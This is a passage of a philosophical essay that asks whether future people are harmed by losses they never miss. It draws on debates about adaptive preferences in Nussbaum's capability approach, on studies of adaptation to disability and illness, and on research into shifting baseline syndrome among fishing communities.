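Baber's account of Vasanti and Jayamma is at least as plausible as Nussbaum's, and it credits them with more sense. It fits the village women less well, since people who don't know they are malnourished are not just being realistic about their prospects. Baber can say that they lacked information, but then has to explain what counts as information. Anyone who learns that a well is contaminated will choose another. It is harder to say that information alone would change someone's view of wife-beating. In Nigeria, the share of women who said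 in surveys that it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. Baber thinks many such women had been reporting the local rules and later found out that people elsewhere live by different ones. Nussbaum could say that the women came to hold better values.

If Baber is right, it becomes harder to defend the objection that future people will not miss what they never had, because a person can go without something she prefers and not miss it. The stipulation that people in a world of plastic trees have all their preferences satisfied would then mean much more than that they are cheerful. They would have no preference for living trees even if someone told them all about them and offered them some at no cost. A few people might feel that way, but a whole population is much less likely to.

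A defender can reply with Bykvist's rule that people's attitudes to a life they do not lead do not count. But this rule would also exclude the village women's preference for clean water in the years before they had it, leaving only their illness as a reason to provide it.

### Who is to say what is central?

A common complaint against Nussbaum is that she tells people what is good for them. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, makes this objection more precise by distinguishing two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions. Nussbaum's list allows this because it requires only that people have opportunities. Secondary recognition respect means treating people as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo argues that a state fails to do this if it officially adopts one account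 of what makes a life human, because it then declares that those who disagree are mistaken about their own lives.

She illustrates the difference with two American documents. The Constitution gives each state two senators, and a citizen can accept that rule without thinking it expresses a deep truth. The Declaration of Independence presents it as a self-evident truth that all men are created equal, which implies that citizens who disagree hold a false belief.

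Nussbaum saw a problem of this kind. Her early work was openly perfectionist, meaning it rested on a view of the human good that holds regardless of what people think of it. From the late 1990s she presented her list of capabilities as a political agreement that people of different religions and philosophies could share. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum never brought her treatment of adaptive preferences into line with this change.

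Suppose two women think hard about one of the ten capabilities and both conclude that it has no value for them. One grew up without it and the other always had it. If Nussbaum counts the second woman's preference as adaptive too, she is judging the preference by its content. If she does not, the deprived woman's preference counts as adaptive unless she changes her mind, while the other woman can disagree with the list and still count as an authority on her own good. Terlazzo says this adds insult to injury for the deprived woman.

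Nussbaum's best answer is that choosing basic guarantees is different from judging individuals. A state can require everyone to respect freedom of conscience without deciding which religion is true, and it can protect opportunities while leaving people free to use or ignore them for good or bad reasons. But Nussbaum also describes the capabilities as valuable in themselves because they make a life fully human, and people who disagree may reasonably take that as a judgment of their lives.

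Terlazzo would call a preference adaptive if the person herself would be very unlikely to want to keep it after reflecting on it in better circumstances. A list of capabilities would then serve as a working guide to the opportunities people need to find out what they want. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) develops this idea by setting requirements for the options a person has, but not for which one she prefers.

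This dispute affects what Nussbaum's view implies about unmissed losses. If her list of central capabilities describes what is good for people, then lacking one makes a life worse whatever the person feels, and premise 2 of the objection is false. If the list is only a political agreement about what institutions owe people, it gives us a reason to reject premise 1, which ties harm to welfare. This political version is easier to defend against Terlazzo, but it does not show that a contented person's life is any worse for lacking a capability.

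### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader keeps the idea of an objective good but asks less of it. As LibreTexts reports, Khader's book of 2011 counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to her basic flourishing.
- We do not think she would have formed it under conditions that were.

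The definition does not require an earlier desire, so it can apply to people born after a loss. Khader deliberately leaves "basic flourishing" vague, because cultures agree more about the basics than about the details. A development worker who suspects that people have adaptive preferences is supposed to work out with them whether they do. Khader warns outsiders against three mistakes: taking a lack of options for a psychological problem, misreading a trade-off between goods, and failing to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. Baber in effect complains that Nussbaum made the first mistake in her treatment of Jayamma.

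The granddaughter's indifference to woods does not meet Khader's first condition, since people can flourish without woods, but indifference to reading might meet all three.

Terlazzo's criticism also applies to Khader, because Khader's definition still relies on a view of flourishing that the person concerned may reject. The requirement to talk to people makes this much less of a problem in a village, where they can be consulted. It doesn't help with people who have not been born, and their culture may be more unfamiliar than any that exists now.

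### Applying the list to future people

Nussbaum says little about later generations. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she sets the problem aside because she assumes that an extension of John Rawls's theory can deal with it. Other writers have tried to apply the capability approach to it directly. Richardson (2018), in *Toward a Capability-Based Account of Intergenerational Justice*, draws on Sen and Nussbaum to explain what people now owe to future people. Van Dijk (2023), in *The Capability Approach as a Road Map for Re-thinking Intergenerational Justice*, specifies capabilities for future generations and for young people growing up now, and argues for focusing on these instead of on resources or welfare.

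Nussbaum's capability approach has two advantages when people don't miss the options they lack. A generation cannot meet its obligations by leaving successors who are content with little, because the approach doesn't use contentment as its standard. Its ten capabilities also specify a minimum level for the threshold account of harm, which can apply even when a policy determines who is born.

Losing some options would clearly leave people below the threshold. If a generation let its schools decay and its grandchildren grew up illiterate and happy, those grandchildren would lack a central capability. The same is true of people who have no vote and have never thought of wanting one.

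Many other losses would not count, because Nussbaum's list gives people grounds to object only when they fall below a threshold. The ten capabilities are general, and people can have each of them in many ways, so being unable to become a samurai or practise a particular trade does not put anyone below it. The granddaughter can watch ducks in the riverside park, which is probably enough contact with other species. She therefore has no complaint about the woods, and she would have none if the town reduced ten parks to three.

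Barry's world of astroturf and electronic birds is different, because no other living things remain in it. On any natural reading, it falls below Nussbaum's threshold for the capability to live in relation to other species. But she is less sure of that capability than of any other. It was not in her first draft, and she added it because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted that no life could be truly human without it. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought it a romantic flourish when people were suffering. Nussbaum admits that she lacks evidence of one-way change here, since people used to nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa. She keeps the capability on the list but says that all this should lower our confidence that it belongs there. Her approach therefore supports Barry's sense of horror in the best-known case of an unmissed loss, but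 only through the capability she finds hardest to defend.

### Can a list drawn up now bind people who live very differently?

Nussbaum's list restricts what people do now, but later generations may leave all the opportunities on it unused. The list is also partial, since it covers what people need for almost any way of life and leaves the rest to them. For these reasons, it is less open than it may look to Barry's objection that it is presumptuous to aim at leaving future people a good life as people today conceive it.

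Nussbaum also expects to revise her list of capabilities. She once treated property as only a means to other things, but gave it a much larger place after women in India told her how much it mattered to own land in their own names. Future people cannot correct her in this way. *The Case for a Foundational Capability of Participation*, a Durham thesis, makes participation the foundation of the capability approach and argues that this should help with adaptive preferences. On such a view, the absence of future people matters even more.

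The mistakes present people might make are not equally serious, though. Later generations can let go of something that nobody turns out to want, but revising the list will not bring back birds that present people have exterminated. This is a reason to include doubtful entries when the loss would be permanent, but not a decisive one, because preservation requires sacrifices and the list offers little help in deciding how much people now should give up.

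Nussbaum thinks the list will last mainly because human nature does not change completely. She quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who remarked that no argument can convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. In her view, culture can blunt the desires for food, health, mobility, security and the use of reason, but cannot remove them. If so, the entries based on those desires should suit people in very different societies. This argument gives much less support to an entry for contact with nature. Watene, in *Strengthening the capability approach*, concludes that the challenges posed by future people and indigenous peoples are good reason to find new foundations for the approach, and bases it on a modified version of the philosopher Tim Mulgan's theory of well-being. On such a foundation, the claim that people need a capability would again be partly a claim about what makes their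 lives go well.

Even if the entries on Nussbaum's list stay the same, someone has to set the thresholds. Her first capability is to live a life of normal length. Baber, who lives in a rich country, regards 85 years as normal, and notes that this is abnormally long by historical standards. Suppose life expectancy fell to 60 and people a century later considered that normal. If "normal" means what each generation is used to, they would meet the threshold, and adaptation would have lowered a standard that was meant to be independent of it. To avoid this, we would have to set the threshold without relying on what people expect. But if we set it at 85, almost everyone who has ever lived would fall short, and so would a great many people alive today.

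## How fully do people adapt, and should contented people be believed?

Premise 3 of the objection assumes that people adapt fully to life without an option. If they adapt only partly, they may be somewhat less happy than they would have been with it. Even if they adapt fully, it is unclear how far their contentment is evidence that their lives go well. Most of the research on both points concerns people who became ill or disabled. Disability is an imperfect stand-in for a closed option, and many disabled people deny that theirs is a misfortune, but researchers have followed thousands of people through the change.

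### Happiness after the onset of disability

Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outside observers would think such lives undesirable. Nearly half gave a less favourable answer, and the figure does not show whether the same people had been happier before.

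Panel surveys can make that comparison because they question the same people every year. Two nationally representative panels included 679 and 272 people who became disabled. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations at onset and recovered little in the following years. A fall of one standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the population to below about five people in six.

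Other researchers have found more recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimate that people regain roughly 30 to 50 percent of the life satisfaction they lose, depending on the severity of the disability, though they describe their calculations as illustrative. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, followed German men of working age from 1984 to 2006 and concluded that those who became disabled returned in time to their earlier satisfaction.

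Severity probably explains some of this disagreement. In a thesis on working-age people in Britain, Poole (2022) found that it had the largest influence on changes in well-being. People with long-term disabilities that were not severe showed no decline, while those with severe long-term disabilities showed no adaptation over seven years. Age may matter too, since *Becoming disabled*, an analysis of an Australian panel, found that the onset of disability did not seem to lower well-being for most adolescents and young adults.

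Older people adapt less fully. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, studied more than 3,500 Europeans who began to have trouble with everyday activities such as washing or dressing. Life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a broader measure of quality of life fell by 0.23, and depression worsened by 0.27. Measuring only life satisfaction would therefore have missed more than half of the harm. People whose difficulties passed returned to their earlier level, but those whose difficulties lasted adapted much less.

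*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) covers 9,543 people in Britain, and its results also depend on the question asked. People's ratings of their life satisfaction and their health both fell sharply at the onset of disability, but life satisfaction then recovered more. This counts against one sceptical explanation, that people become more generous on every scale, since both ratings should then have recovered equally. People may still lower their standards for a good life in particular. A man who would once have rated his present life 5 out of 10 may now rate it 7 because he has seen how much worse things can get.

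Data from the longest British panel, which runs from 1991 to 2018, also suggest lasting effects. Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones (2024), in *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing*, note that people who become disabled are often already disadvantaged, so comparing them with everyone else exaggerates the effects of disability. After allowing for this, they still found that both becoming disabled and staying disabled for longer had negative effects.

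People do not adapt equally to every kind of loss. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2007) used twenty years of German data and could not rule out complete adaptation to divorce, widowhood or being laid off, but they found little adaptation to unemployment. So a loss can keep making people unhappy even when it causes no physical pain. However, unemployed people usually want a job and know others who have one, while someone born after an option has closed for everyone may neither want it nor know anyone who has it.

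People adapt to gains as well. *Hedonic Adaptation to Treatment* reports on Ugandan adults with lower-limb disabilities who received orthotic equipment. They moved about more easily and were more satisfied with their lives for some months, but within a year their satisfaction had returned to its original level. Their aspirations had also changed, including the income they considered sufficient. If the value of an option were its lasting effect on satisfaction, being able to walk better would have been worth almost nothing to them, and most people would reject that measure before accepting that conclusion.

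### Does it help to know that a loss is permanent?

Losses that people don't miss are often irreversible, and some evidence suggests that irreversibility makes contentment easier. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) studied 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or ileostomy, in which a surgeon makes an opening in the abdomen so that waste passes into a bag. For 41 of them, surgeons might later reverse the operation and restore normal bowel function. For the other 30, it was permanent. Which kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy, so the split between the two groups is about as close to random as an ethical study of this question could get.

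The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

| Measure and group | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

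The largest change was a rise of 0.62 standard deviations on the ladder among patients with permanent ostomies. The falls among patients with reversible ostomies were small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that they failed to adapt than that they got worse. The two groups had similar trouble with symptoms. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who expect to recover may put off the pain of accepting their condition, or may keep comparing the present with the better future they hope for.

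Only 33 patients had usable scores at both the start and the end. The study also dropped the scores of patients who had their ostomies reversed in the meantime, including 13 before the six-month survey. Those who remained in the reversible group were therefore still waiting for a reversal, some of them possibly because their recovery was going badly.

A study ten times the size gives little support to the idea that patients adapt better when they have no hope of reversal. Whiteley, Randall and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of adjustment to a temporary or permanent ostomy using the OAI-23*, followed 700 Australian patients for up to nine months. They found only small differences between patients with temporary and permanent ostomies, and none was statistically significant beyond two weeks after discharge. Over time, both groups became more anxiously preoccupied, and neither regained its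 earlier confidence about social occasions. The questionnaire measured adjustment to the ostomy, not satisfaction with life, so this is not an exact replication. But one of its four scales measured acceptance, and patients with permanent ostomies should have scored higher on it if having no hope of reversal helps people adapt. Whiteley, Stanaway and Randall (2026), in *Strategies for learning to live again*, still say that little is known about the difference between the two groups.

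If permanence does help people adapt, that favours the objection, but it also has the awkward consequence that making a loss permanent can seem better than leaving it reversible. Suppose Clark's town has cleared its last wood. If the council leaves the land empty, the old resident may go on hoping that someone will replant it, and if the council builds on it, she may settle down. If only her contentment counts, the council should build. Smith and colleagues draw no such conclusion for medicine. They write that almost no one would willingly choose a permanent disability over a temporary one, and that doctors should probably not recommend a permanent ostomy where a temporary one is possible. A preference theorist can agree because the patients want their normal function back, and a hedonist can agree because the years after the reversal may be happier. Neither reason applies to the granddaughter,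 who doesn't want the woods and may be just as happy without them.

Permanence also matters less in her case, because she has no hope to give up. But if the council announced that it might plant a new wood in ten years, she might start to hope for it and become slightly less happy with the river.

### Patients, former patients and everyone else

Healthy people usually think that living with an illness is worse than patients say it is. Researchers often measure the gap with a time trade-off, in which they ask how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the condition:

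value of the condition = equivalent years in full health ÷ years with the condition

Someone who thinks nine healthy years are as good as ten with a colostomy gives life with a colostomy a value of 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Someone who would accept as few as six healthy years instead gives it 0.6.

Smith and several of the same colleagues had used this method in *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006). They surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 patients, including 100 whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. So having lived with the condition did not close the gap between patients and the public, or did not close it permanently.

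One explanation is that the former patients felt free to admit how bad it had been. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that they misremembered. On this view, a former patient asked about her colostomy infers how unpleasant it must have been from her general beliefs about colostomies, much as someone who had never had one would. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because it has no record of how the former patients felt at the time.

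A study of kidney patients came closer to doing that. As Christian Jarrett describes it for the British Psychological Society, Jason Riis and colleagues gave pocket computers to 49 people on dialysis and to a healthy comparison group, and prompted them to rate their mood about every 90 minutes for a week. This leaves little room for faulty memory and makes it harder for people to pretend to be happier than they are. The patients were about as happy as the comparison group. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis*, the report of the study, adds that healthy people failed to foresee this when they imagined being on dialysis. The patients were also quite accurate when they estimated or recalled their own moods, whereas the healthy group underestimated how good their own moods were.

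Patients sometimes rate a condition worse than outsiders do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain gave pain a lower value than people without it did. If patients were just defending whatever life they had, we would expect people in pain to defend theirs too. Patients' judgements seem to respond to what the condition is like, which is a reason to take favourable ones seriously.

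People are less reliable when they predict their future well-being than when they report their present well-being. Peeters, Smith and Loewenstein found that people with new disabilities overestimated how much their well-being would improve. Outsiders make the opposite mistake and expect too little adaptation.

Some of the disagreement may involve no error. *It must be awful for them* suggests that patients and others start from different reference points. People tend to see differences near their present state as large and differences between distant states as small. A man who already uses a bag may see a great difference between one that leaks and one that doesn't, while his healthy neighbour sees both as much worse than being healthy.

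### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a way to settle such disagreements in *Utilitarianism* (1861). One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. The preferences of people who know only one of the two do not count. Mill anticipated the objection that people who have known the higher pleasures often sink into lower ones. He answered that people easily lose the capacity for the higher ones if they have no chance to use it, and that they take up the lower ones because these are all they can get or can still enjoy. His answer is close to an account of adaptive preferences, and it came more than a century before Elster's.

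Former colostomy patients qualify as judges under Mill's rule because they have lived both with and without the condition. Current patients qualify too, since they had normal bowel function before their operations, but the two groups disagree. Mill's rule works where experienced people largely agree, so it does not settle this case. Each group compares its present state with one it has to remember, and Smith and colleagues give a reason to distrust at least some of those memories.

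Asking people who have lived both with and without an option works better in some of Nussbaum's cases. The women near Mahabubnagar had lived without clean water and then with it, and they were almost unanimous in preferring clean water. But they had gained an option, whereas later generations lose options that earlier ones had. The old resident who has known the town with and without its woods is a competent judge only if sour grapes have not distorted her judgement. After she and her contemporaries die, the town's only competent judges will be people who have lived near a forest elsewhere, and if the option has vanished everywhere, there will be no new ones.

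Under Mill's rule, the granddaughter's generation could not settle the matter by being content, even unanimously, because they have known only life without woods. The rule also disqualifies present people, who know life with woods but have never lived in the later town with whatever it has gained in exchange. Their dismay rests on a forecast of life there, and the dialysis study suggests that people make such forecasts badly.

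Terlazzo, whose criticism of Nussbaum was about respect for people's own judgement, argued in 2017 that whether an adaptive preference is good for someone can also depend on whether we judge it from before or after she acquired it. Some experiences change what a person values. Once she has changed, what she has adapted to may be better for her than the alternative would now be. But before the change, it might have been better for her to undergo a different one that would have left her with other preferences.

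Suppose the old resident has loved the riverside park for twenty years. Moving her to a forest village might now only harm her. On the day of the vote, however, she had good reason to want the future in which she kept both the woods and her love of them. Critics can therefore condemn the vote without telling her that her present life is a poor one. This argument helps with people who adapt during their own lives, but the granddaughter's only earlier point of view is that of a small child who has no opinion of woods or rivers yet. To say that she would have done better to grow up near a wood, we need to know which of the two adult lives would be better. If she would be equally satisfied in both, her point of view as a child cannot decide that.

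### When doubting contentment silences people

People have often used doubts about adaptation to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that the capability approach does this, an argument Jessica Begon sets out in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). On Barnes's reading, Nussbaum's list of basic goods implies that a disabled person lacks at least one of them, such as bodily health or the use of her senses. If she says she prefers her life as it is, she prefers something worse than she should, so her preference counts as adaptive and is disregarded. Begon notes that this threatens to be circular, because only people with reliable preferences help to draw up the list, and people count as having reliable preferences only if they value what is on it.

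A theory that discards disabled people's testimony loses the most direct evidence about what their lives are like, and will repeat whatever outsiders already believed. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, writes that the unjustified mistrust of a group whose views already get too little attention may also be a serious "epistemic injustice", meaning a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. But she thinks taking every report of satisfaction at face value is dangerous too, because people might then overlook oppression on the grounds that nobody complains.

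Barnes would distrust preferences that arise from social wrongs and trust those that arise from a person's own characteristics, such as her sex or sexuality, and she puts disability in the second group. Begon doubts that this distinction can show which preferences to trust, since some disabilities are disabling mainly because of how other people have arranged things. Because the word "adaptive" conflates two questions, she proposes calling a preference *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, and *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to.

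Whether a preference serves someone's interests is a separate question from whether it shows what they are owed. Aesop's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, would be better off if he wanted them and got them, but nobody owes him grapes. A malnourished widow may sensibly put her children's meals before her own, because she cares more about them or will need them to look after her when she is old. Her preference serves her interests as well as any could in her situation, but it does not show that she is owed less food. Officials can disregard it when deciding who gets what without calling her irrational.

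Begon identifies justice-adaptive preferences by asking whether a person had the central opportunities when she formed her preferences. Her opinion of an opportunity can count even if she doesn't value it, but only if she had it. Begon thinks most disabled people meet this condition. Barnes had treated blind and deaf people as unable to use their senses, and Begon replies that using one's senses does not have to mean using all five. When a deaf person lacks a central opportunity, such as education or work, the cause is usually a society that hearing people designed for themselves. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different because no change to society would remove all of the deprivation.

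This rule handles the case of a generation that grows up illiterate and happy well. Its members have never been able to read, so their indifference to reading cannot show that people aren't owed the ability to read. This conclusion need not mean that they are foolish or that their happiness is fake.

But Begon also holds that the list changes with what people can reasonably expect. Someone in the sixteenth century who had the opportunities then considered central did not have justice-adaptive preferences, even if his health was as bad as that of the twentieth-century widows. If an option closes and reasonable expectations fall with it, later people will have everything on their own century's list, and their contentment will no longer be suspect. How much protection the rule gives therefore depends on what counts as reasonable. A society that still has books and could train teachers can reasonably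 expect to be literate, whatever its members are used to. But nobody can reasonably expect to see an extinct bird, so the rule gives the least protection against the most permanent losses.

### People who never had the option

Nearly all the studies of adaptation follow people who lost something. Dickson and colleagues leave out anyone disabled from birth or childhood because they want to measure the effect of becoming disabled. Yet someone who has never been able to walk or hear is closer to the granddaughter's situation than someone who lost the ability at forty. A person who loses her sight in middle age remembers what she used to see, and she may also lose her job and have to relearn how to cook and travel. Someone born blind doesn't have to adjust to these losses. The incomplete recovery in the panel surveys may therefore overstate how much people suffer from lacking what they never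 had, so those surveys don't refute premise 3.

The testimony of people who grew up without a sense supports the same conclusion. Barnes quotes Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. Keller described a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life", and reminded sighted readers how much they fail to notice with their hands. Begon also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote that when deaf people demand justice, they insist that sign language is as good as speech and that a life without music can be good, rather than asking for compensation because they can't hear.

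Begon allows that a deaf person's preference for a life without music might be well-being adaptive, since she might be better off if she could hear some. But a critic who says so must explain why an outsider should overrule her, and the studies of patients give several reasons for caution. The outsider is guessing about a life she knows in detail, but he knows music and she does not, so neither is a competent judge in Mill's sense.

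Even this comparison is imperfect, because a deaf child grows up among people who can hear. They can tell her what she is missing, and she has to use schools and workplaces that suit them. In Begon's view, deafness would not be a disability in a largely deaf society that communicated without speech. If so, a closed option may trouble people least when it has closed for everyone, which is the situation the objection describes. Pain is the clearest exception, because a chronic headache would hurt even if everyone had one. Premise 3 is most plausible for options whose absence causes no continuing pain, fear or exhaustion. Those are also the options whose loss is least likely to show up when people are asked how happy they are.

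## Do later generations notice what earlier ones lost?

A deaf child can learn about music from the people around her, but someone born after an option has closed for everyone can learn of it only from older people or from records, and may never hear of it at all. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that even experts who track such losses for a living tend to underestimate them. Fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks and mix of species at the start of their own careers as undamaged, and measure later changes against that baseline. Their successors start with smaller stocks and treat those as undamaged, so each generation records a moderate decline rather than the full one.

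Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome. He later extended the idea beyond his own profession, writing in The Solutions Journal that every generation first assesses the world it finds and judges later changes against that. In this general sense, a shifting baseline means that each generation tends to take the world of its youth as normal. The psychologist Peter Kahn's related idea, environmental generational amnesia, gives more weight to childhood. As Soga and Gaston (2018) explain it in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, people base their idea of a healthy environment largely on what they experienced as children, and do not imagine earlier states.

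If Pauly and Kahn are right, their work partly supports premise 3 of the objection, because people can hardly want something back if they don't know it has gone. But people can also know about a loss without missing what was lost. Most people in Britain know that wolves once lived there, and few of them miss the wolves, so knowing about a loss is poor evidence of missing it.

### Two ways to forget a forest

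Generational amnesia occurs when older people know how things used to be but their knowledge does not reach the young. Personal amnesia occurs when people who lived through a change no longer remember it correctly. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, shifting baseline researchers use the word "amnesia" because people are unaware that they have lost the knowledge.

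Clark's town can show how the two differ. Suppose records put the forest at 100 acres in 1960 and 50 acres today, and an interviewer asks four residents how large it was in 1960.

| Resident | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 75 | 100 acres | She remembers correctly |
| Man of 20 | 50 acres | Generational amnesia: nobody told him |
| Man of 75 | 50 acres | Personal amnesia: he saw the change and has forgotten it |
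| Another woman of 75 | 300 acres | She remembers a larger change than took place |

Some older people who say that fish used to be bigger are wrong, and an interviewer cannot tell which ones without independent records. Papworth and colleagues therefore proposed in 2009 that researchers should claim to have found a shifting baseline only if the environment has changed and the changes people report are consistent with independent data. A difference between age groups suggests generational amnesia only when both conditions are met.

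Papworth and colleagues applied these conditions to hunters in two villages in central Gabon and to residents of a village in Yorkshire. Soga and Gaston report that younger residents of the Yorkshire village were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over the previous 20 years. A 25-year-old could have learned about most of that change only from other people or from books. Some difference between the ages is therefore unsurprising, but it suggests that older villagers had not passed on much of what they knew about birds.

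The two kinds of amnesia affect the objection differently. Someone could remind a man who has forgotten the larger forest of what he once had, but the man of 20 never had it and must rely on other people's accounts that the forest was once twice the size.

### What fishers know about the sea their grandparents fished

Most of the early evidence comes from fishing communities. In one of the first quantitative tests, published in 2005, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had been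 common within living memory.

Some of this gap would appear even if everyone's memory were perfect. A man who has fished for 50 years has had more time to see a site decline than one who has fished for five, and more chances to have an exceptional day. But if the older fishers had passed on what they knew, the younger ones could have named the same lost sites without having fished them.

*Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities* (Turvey, Barrett and colleagues, 2010) tested more directly whether people had heard of what was gone. The study asked in particular about the baiji, a river dolphin that a 2006 survey had failed to find, and the Chinese paddlefish, which could grow to seven metres and whose population had collapsed in the 1980s. According to Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010), the team interviewed 599 people aged 22 to 90, and helped them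 with photographs, local names and descriptions.

Overall, 89.7 percent had heard of the baiji and 66.2 percent of the paddlefish, but more than 70 percent of people under 40 had never heard of the paddlefish. Turvey told Mongabay that old fishermen would explain how to catch a paddlefish or what a baiji tasted like, while a man of 30 or 40 sitting a couple of metres away had no idea what they were talking about. The people who had this knowledge were still alive and in the same village, but had apparently never mentioned it.

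People may have remembered the baiji longer because they had more reasons to talk about it. It appeared in myths and legends along the river, and conservationists publicised its decline, whereas hardly anyone campaigned for the paddlefish. How fast a community forgets therefore seems to depend partly on what people do to remember. Turvey limited his conclusion to "certain cultural environments at least".

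Turvey and colleagues found that people of every age, including those who had forgotten the animals, were strongly aware that the river was deteriorating. Its annual fish harvest fell by 77 percent between the 1950s and the 1990s, and more than 90 percent of the fishermen did not want their children to take up fishing. A young fisherman on the Yangtze thus minds being poor even though he does not miss the paddlefish. Premise 3 fits him if the option he lost was seeing or catching a giant fish, but not if it was making a decent living from the river.

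Young people can also know that an animal exists but misunderstand why they never see it. In Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73 percent of the older fishers who used beach seines, a type of net, recognised that a certain shark had been overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. Nagel held that blindness is no misfortune for a mole because moles are naturally blind, and the beginners think of the shark's absence in much the same way. They mistake the result of overfishing for a fact of nature, so it does not occur to them that they lost anything or that anyone was responsible. Species that earlier fishers ignored or used as bait have become the main catch.

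### Smaller fish at the same price

None of these interviews shows whether people enjoy a depleted environment any less. A study from Florida comes closer, though it didn't involve interviewing anyone about their memories. For decades, boats in Key West have taken paying passengers out to the reefs for the day. At the dock, the crew hang the largest fish on a board, and the passenger who caught the biggest one usually wins a small pool of money. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in old photographs of these boards, using the board's height as a scale, and in new photographs she took in 2007.

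| | 1956–1960 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of a displayed fish | 19.9 kg | 2.3 kg |
| Average length of a displayed fish | 91.7 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Average length of a displayed shark | 195.2 cm | 90.9 cm |

The average weight of a trophy fish had fallen by 88 percent. Bans on catching some of the largest species explain part of the fall, but McClenachan still found a significant decline when she left those species out. The old photographs also show smaller fish piled below the boards because the crews had not thought them worth hanging up.

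Adjusted for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the period. The number of trips and the number of passengers per trip did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006, the years with data. McClenachan concludes that customers were paying the same for a less valuable product, and attributes this to a shifted baseline among recreational fishers.

A defender of the objection could use the same evidence to support it. If the customers of 2007 paid as much as those of 1957 and came in similar numbers, perhaps they enjoyed the day as much, and in that case the product was no less valuable to them. The winner of the pool presumably still went home pleased. The figures are consistent with this view but support it only weakly. Passengers may have been paying mainly for the sun and the boat ride, in which case the price is little guide to how much they valued the fish.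 They also had no option to pay more for a trip to the reef as it was in 1957. And people may pay the same for a trip even if they enjoy it less than they would have enjoyed the earlier one.

### How common is it?

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Older people had higher baselines on 55 measures, meaning they thought of a richer environment as normal or perceived more decline. Younger people had higher baselines on 9, and 13 were unclear. Older people therefore had higher baselines on 71 percent of all measures, or 86 percent of those with clear results.

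The pattern appeared most often for natural resources such as fish, in 22 of 23 measures. For climate, it appeared in 24 of 42, and 11 were unclear. Soga and Gaston think publication bias may explain part of this difference. Researchers who study fishers often set out to find a shifting baseline, and those who fail to find one may not publish. The size of the effect also varied widely. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80 percent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference between generations.

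A more basic limitation is that every study compared people of different ages at a single time instead of following a population over the years. If young people have always known less than their elders about how things used to be, and catch up as they grow older, they would have lower baselines in every survey even though the community's baseline was not falling. Only repeated surveys can rule this out. About four-fifths of the measures also came from fishers, farmers and others who work directly with natural resources, so they are weaker evidence about people who don't.

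Some communities do notice decline. On the island of Sainte-Marie in Madagascar, 93 percent of the men and all the women who fished said that fish had become less abundant, according to *What can be learned from fishers’ perceptions for fishery management planning*. More than half of the men listed species that had vanished, giving 31 local names, and more than 20 fishers mentioned the dugong, a large marine mammal. The answers are not broken down by age, so younger fishers may have known less than older ones. But the decline had driven more than half of the men to fish farther offshore, and people are unlikely to overlook a change that adds hours to their working day.

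Soga and Gaston also note a possible exception to the claim that shifted baselines lead managers to set targets too low, citing Jones, Turvey and Papworth's assessment of British nature reserve managers. These managers have records to consult and a professional reason to consult them.

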